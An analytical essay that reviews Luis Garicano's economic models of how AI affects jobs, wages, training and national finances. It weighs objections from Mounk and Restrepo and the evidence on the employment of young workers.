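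Travel agents are an example of a bundle that broke. Online booking took over the searching and ticketing, and Garicano cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics that put employment more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, which Garicano presents as proof that the remaining human work became more valuable. But if 40% of the jobs remain and relative pay is 1.14 times as high, total pay in the occupation has fallen by more than half relative to average earnings. Some of the rise in average pay may also have come from lower-paid agents leaving.

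His comparison of accountants with bookkeeping clerks is more encouraging. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680, and projects 5% growth through 2034, compared with a 6% decline for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Garicano says the clerks record transactions, a task that is easy to separate from others, while accountants apply tax law to a particular client and take legal responsibility for audits. Both projections are in the direction his theory predicts, but a 6% fall over a decade is much smaller than the collapse he expects once AI can do a simple job alone.

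### Mounk's objections

Mounk agrees with Garicano that a job is more than its easiest tasks, but he doubts that this will protect many people. Garicano told him that whoever does the one task AI can't do will capture the income. Mounk answered that this depends on how many people employers need and how many can do the work. He gave the example of drivers, who by his estimate make up about 5% of working men worldwide. If self-driving cars need only ten brilliant supervisors, those ten will become rich and the drivers will get nothing. If they need a thousand supervisors and a million people qualify, even the thousand will earn little.

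Garicano replied that driving is an unusually clear and repetitive task, and that most jobs contain many places where people remain scarce. A few months later, he largely accepted Mounk's conditions, which messy jobs do not always meet. He told William Blair that workers will do best if they have a strong bundle, if demand for their service grows a lot when it becomes cheaper, and if something still stops everyone else from entering their profession.

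Mounk also worries that if demand for white-collar work fell by a quarter over 10 or 20 years, workers might gradually lose their bargaining power without any crisis that forced governments to act. Garicano conceded that the transition could be hard. He compared it to Engels' pause, the period from roughly 1790 to 1840 when British wages stagnated or fell during the Industrial Revolution, before living standards rose strongly. He expects several things to ease the transition this time, including work that AI doesn't affect, growing demand for health care and occupations nobody has thought of yet.

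The comparison is less comforting than Garicano intends. Fifty years is longer than a working life, so many of the workers who were hurt never saw the benefit. He also told William Blair that industrial machines eventually raised wages because each machine needed a worker to run it. Autonomous AI by definition doesn't need one, so it wouldn't raise wages in that way.

The last dispute is about robots. Mounk thinks they are improving so quickly that it is risky to rely on nursing, plumbing or dog walking for the next 20 or 30 years. Garicano agrees that capable robots are "not that far off." He argues that investors can always build more of them, so competition will make them cheap and most of the benefit will go to their users. Land, energy and any human labor still needed will then be scarce. That explains why robot makers might not earn extraordinary profits, but not how much human labor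 would still be needed. Cheap robots would also weaken many of the bundles in his second tier, which combine thinking with physical work.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Garicano's argument would be hard to sustain if AI could already do whole jobs. The closest thing to a direct test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents' work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

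These are complete projects that professionals did for a living, so the rise is evidence against the view that AI can handle only fragments of work. It is less damaging to Garicano's theory, because freelance projects are mostly work that someone has already unbundled. The client has decided what she wants, written it down and found it worthwhile to hand the work to a stranger. The agent doesn't have to discover what she really needs, settle a dispute between departments or keep a customer's trust for years. An agent that fails on 59% of these projects also leaves the client with a lot of checking, unless she can tell beforehand which ones it will get right.

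But firms decide how much of their work to specify. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes job boundaries as a balance between the gains from dividing work and the cost of recombining it. An agent that can complete almost any well-described project for a few dollars increases those gains, so firms will try harder to turn messy work into clear instructions. If they succeed, scores on the index will matter for many jobs beyond those freelancers do today.

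## Who would gain and who would lose?

In his NBER paper, Garicano asks when AI would replace people as engines replaced horses, by doing their work for less. He argues that being cheaper isn't enough for AI to make people redundant. Once AI is widespread, income goes to whatever is still scarce, which could be compute, human time or the work itself.

### Three ways to divide the income

The model builds on the knowledge hierarchy, so a solved problem is still worth 1. It has four quantities:

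- AI ability, z_AI, is the share of problems the AI solves on its own.
- Compute is the number of problems AI can attempt in a given period.
- The stock of opportunities is the number of problems in that period that someone has defined clearly enough for a worker or an AI to attempt for pay. A client's file at a law firm would be one.
- C is the cost of creating one more opportunity.

Garicano first assumes that the stock of opportunities is fixed. Who earns the income then depends on whether there is enough compute to attempt them all and whether the AI is autonomous.

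| Situation | Price of compute | Price of an opportunity | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | z_AI | 0 | Owners of compute and everyone who works |
| Compute is abundant and AI is autonomous | 0 | z_AI | Owners of opportunities and people more able than the AI |
| Compute is abundant but AI needs a person | 0 | 0 | Workers |

When compute is scarce, an extra unit can always solve more problems, so its rent equals the value of what it produces. Everyone has work, because anyone who solves a problem saves compute that a firm would otherwise rent. Garicano compares workers' wages to a payment for fuel efficiency.

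If compute outgrows the opportunities, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero. Suppose the AI is autonomous and solves 60% of problems. A firm can use free AI on an opportunity and expect to earn 0.6, so firms bid the price of opportunities up to 0.6. A person who solves only 50% can't earn that price back, so she loses her work. People who know more than the AI still work on the problems it can't solve, but there are fewer such people as it improves.

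Workers receive all the income if every problem still needs a person, perhaps because the law requires one or the work involves a physical act. Human time is then the only thing in short supply. Wages also become more equal, because free AI makes up for much of what less able workers don't know. Garicano sees radiology as an example today, because a person is still legally liable for each case.

### What it costs to create work

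Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create opportunities at a cost of C each. Competition stops them from charging more than C, and nobody will pay more for an opportunity than the AI can earn from it. Its price is therefore

min(C, z_AI),

and compute gets the rest of z_AI.

If an AI agent produces 0.6 per opportunity (z_AI = 0.6) and each opportunity costs 0.2 (C = 0.2), a unit of compute earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Entrepreneurs keep creating work until all the compute is in use, and people keep their jobs. Someone exactly as able as the AI earns 0.4, the rent of the agent that could replace her. Someone who knows nothing can take every problem to the AI. If each question uses half a unit of the AI's time, she pays 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for help and 0.2 for the opportunity, and keeps the remaining 0.2 of the 0.6.

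With C = 0.7, a new opportunity would cost more than it could bring in, so nobody would create one. If compute is abundant, existing opportunities sell for 0.6, compute earns nothing, and people less able than the AI lose their work.

Garicano describes C as the cost of turning a messy need into a clear task. Someone has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. He concludes that governments can protect employment by making these steps cheaper, for instance by improving access to data or clarifying liability rules.

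That advice seems to conflict with his work on bundles, where people are safer if their jobs are hard to turn into clear tasks. Both claims can be true, because easy packaging lets firms strip tasks out of existing jobs and lets entrepreneurs create new work. But people who lose their old jobs have to be able to do the new ones. The model assumes they can, because its workers differ only in how much they know, not in what they know about.

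Positive wages can also be very low. If C rises to 0.59, compute earns 0.01, and so does a worker who matches the AI. She is employed in the model, but in practice she would probably need another source of income.

Garicano also takes the amount of compute as given. Suppose the rent is 0.4 but new compute costs only 0.1 to supply. Firms will keep adding compute and will need more opportunities to use it on. If they take the easiest ones first, C will rise. Expansion stops when C reaches 0.5, because the rent is then down to 0.1, and the wage of a worker who matches the AI will have fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 as well. The value of solutions could also fall. Garicano's case against explosive growth assumes that people eventually have enough of what AI makes cheap, but this model values every additional solution as much as the last.

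### Restrepo's vanishing labor share

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that compute grows without limit and that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, if it has enough compute. Employing a person then saves the compute it would take to replace her, so her wage can't stay above what that compute would produce elsewhere. If replacing an accountant for a year takes compute that could otherwise produce $30,000 of output, no firm will keep paying her $50,000.

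The labor share, the part of national income that workers receive, then tends to zero. In the long run it can't exceed

H / (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers. If both are 100, workers get at most half of all income. Once Q reaches 9,900 they get at most 1%, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they would together earn at least as much as they could there. The result applies to total wages, so some workers could still lose heavily. The proof fails if production needs scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them.

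Garicano and Restrepo differ over whether work can run out. Restrepo assumes there is always useful work for extra compute, so compute keeps a price and human labor keeps some value. Garicano allows for a shortage of work, which is why his model can produce unemployment. But he holds compute fixed, so his model doesn't show how the labor share changes as compute grows.

Adding compute to Garicano's example brings his result close to Restrepo's. Suppose z_AI = 0.6 and C = 0.2, and there are 99 AI agents for every worker of the same ability. A worker and her 99 agents together produce 100 × 0.6 = 60, but she still earns 0.4, less than 1% of the total. So everyone can have a job while almost all the income goes elsewhere. A third of the 60 pays for creating the opportunities, and Garicano doesn't specify who receives it. If people did that work, the labor share would be much higher.

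In Restrepo's account, the sudden jumps that Garicano predicts occur when compute is plentiful and automation is limited by the quality of algorithms. A worker's wage then drops abruptly once AI can do the last of her tasks. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly.

### Are young workers already losing?

The most closely watched evidence so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that a bad year for a firm would not distort the result. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. Experienced workers had no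 comparable decline.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their findings in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. On a simpler measure, the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Since November 2022, young workers' employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others, which leaves a gap of about 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, as Garicano's theory would suggest.

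Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. The May 2026 version of the paper uses data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment kept to its earlier trend. Here too, the main cause of the decline was slower hiring.

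The decline began surprisingly early, when AI could do much less than it can now. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, points out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work had made juniors harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the decline was not notable until 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that the decline began early because firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms overestimated AI, some of the jobs could come back.

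The gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, which higher rates can't easily explain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it appears before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They do not present their figures as proof that AI is the cause.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't searching. Young people could still be shut out of exposed occupations if they are finding other work, though that work may not offer the same career prospects.

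In experiments, AI assistants help novices most, yet firms now want fewer of them. Garicano's explanation is that AI helps juniors until it crosses the autonomy threshold, the point at which it can do their work without them. Hosseini and Lichtinger show that demand for juniors can fall before then. If AI takes over some junior tasks and speeds up the rest, a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer juniors, even if a person still checks everything. Falling junior employment therefore doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold.

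### Who will train the next experts?

Firms have long had a reason not to pay for general training. The economist Gary Becker observed that workers can take general skills to a rival, so the firm that trained them may never recover the cost. Professional firms get around this by recovering the cost through the work juniors do while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. She accepts dull work and earns less than she brings in, and in return she learns the profession.

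AI can now do much of that dull work for almost nothing, so juniors have less to pay with. But AI may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which makes training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the contest between these two effects. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

output of a fully trained expert ÷ output of a novice who can just outperform AI.

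If an expert using AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who can just beat AI, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. For instance, if the novice produces $100,000 a year and the expert produces $400,000, the ratio is 4 and the guarantee holds. If AI improves so that a novice must produce $200,000 to beat it, while the expert's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable as before.

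The number e comes from how a firm would time the training. The firm teaches the junior just fast enough to keep her from leaving, so in a simple version of the bargain her output grows at the rate of interest. Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work but means starting her at a lower level. The most profitable length is 1 divided by the interest rate, or ten years at 10%, during which her output grows by a factor of e. If AI can already do the work of the early years, the firm has to start her at a higher level and has less to teach. At a ratio of 2, the ten years shrink to about seven.

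A low ratio matters less if AI can do nearly everything an expert can, because society then loses little when firms stop training people. The danger lies at intermediate ratios. At a ratio of 2, for example, an expert still produces twice as much as someone who can barely beat the AI, but a firm may find it unprofitable to train one. If many firms stop training people for this reason, there may be too few experts in 10 or 15 years to catch the AI's mistakes.

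Garicano told Epoch AI that nobody has measured the ratio, and any estimate would soon be out of date. Furman believes AI could already do 95% of his first job at the Council of Economic Advisers if senior economists directed it. He also says that the job and its mentoring made him the person he is today.

Some remedies would relieve firms of part of the cost of training. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds firms up to 90% of wages during certified training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo said that universities could instead bring students to a level where they add more than AI does alone. That would spare firms the unprofitable early years, but universities would have to teach some of the tacit knowledge that people have so far learned on the job.

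### Why top experts could gain most

Garicano expects the opposite at the top of a profession. The labor economist Sherwin Rosen explained why stars earn so much more than people who are almost as good. Hundreds of millions can watch the same footballer, and no number of average players can replace him. AI could similarly raise the earnings of a top lawyer or programmer by letting her apply her judgment to far more work. But Garicano thinks fewer people will stay far enough ahead of AI to benefit as it improves.

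His evidence is the pay of leading AI researchers, some of whom have received offers of $100 million. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called that sum over four years "actually pretty cheap" for the value these researchers create. But they build AI, and a few very rich companies are competing for them, so their pay doesn't show that the best accountants or doctors will earn much more by using it.

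### How Europe could get higher interest rates without growth

Whole countries could lose as well. In a *Silicon Continent* essay from August 2025, Garicano draws on a model by the economist Adrien Auclert and three colleagues in which the interest rate balances the supply of assets with the demand for them. AI would increase the supply, because companies would sell shares and bonds to pay for data centers and investors would expect higher profits. It would also reduce saving, because faster growth makes young workers richer relative to retired people, and the young save less. Both changes would raise interest rates. If AI reversed the fall in productivity growth since the 1950s, rates would rise by 1.18 percentage points.

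A government can afford higher interest rates if its economy also grows faster. But capital moves between countries, so Europe would pay the higher rates even if its firms were slow to adopt AI. The cost is roughly public debt, as a share of GDP, times the rise in rates beyond any rise in growth. For a rise of one percentage point, Silicon Continent estimates that France, with debt at 113% of GDP, would need permanent spending cuts or tax increases of 1% of GDP, and Italy, with debt at 135%, would need 1.3%. For the full 1.18 points, the same calculation gives about 1.3% for France and 1.6% for Italy.

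Interest rates might not rise, however. In the interview with Epoch AI, Potlogea suggested that people who fear for their jobs could save more, which would push rates down. Garicano accepted that this could happen, and that greater inequality would have the same effect because the rich save more, but he expects faster growth to matter more.

Potlogea also pointed out that Europe lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows, so higher rates would make Europeans richer. Garicano agreed, but said the gains would be uneven. Dutch workers would benefit through their large pension funds. In France and Spain, where today's workers pay for today's pensions, he estimates that only the richest 3–5% have significant financial assets. This makes taxation part of the problem, since either country could gain overall while its government struggles to pay its debts.

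### Which companies keep the profits?

Garicano expects chip makers to keep much of the profit from AI, because their experience is very hard for a newcomer to match. Cloud companies can hold on to customers by making it costly to move data elsewhere. He expects less profit for the companies that make the models, and told Epoch AI that he switches between Gemini, Claude and OpenAI whenever one gets a better feature. That could change if an assistant stores so much about its users that they can't easily leave, so he wants people to be able to take their data with them.

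Garicano advises Europe to let others pay for the models and data centers and to concentrate on using AI. In terms of his NBER model, Europe owns little of the compute but has plenty of opportunities, such as problems to solve in hospitals, factories and public services. The income could shift to Europe if compute becomes abundant, but much of it will go to American companies if chips remain scarce.

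### Can governments steer AI towards helping workers?

Daron Acemoglu, whose low growth forecast Garicano rejects, argues that societies can choose to develop technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Garicano doubts this because the United States and China are racing each other, so if one held back, the other would go ahead. He also asks who "we" are when people say that we can direct technology, since truck drivers, lawyers, AI companies and governments all want different things.

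Garicano offers Europe as a warning. He says about 15 studies of its data protection law found harm to business, including less venture capital and fewer start-ups, and he fears the EU's AI Act will add to the harm. Those studies are evidence that regulation can drive technology away, but they don't test whether a policy designed to help workers would succeed.

Garicano's own models give Acemoglu some support. In the NBER paper, workers receive all the income when compute is abundant and every problem needs a person, and a law can create that need. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a ban on autonomous AI would likewise protect the lowest earners. Garicano also expects lawyers and doctors, who have lobbies that shop assistants and junior analysts lack, to win rules that protect their work. He therefore does think people can steer AI, at least when they belong to a well-organized profession.
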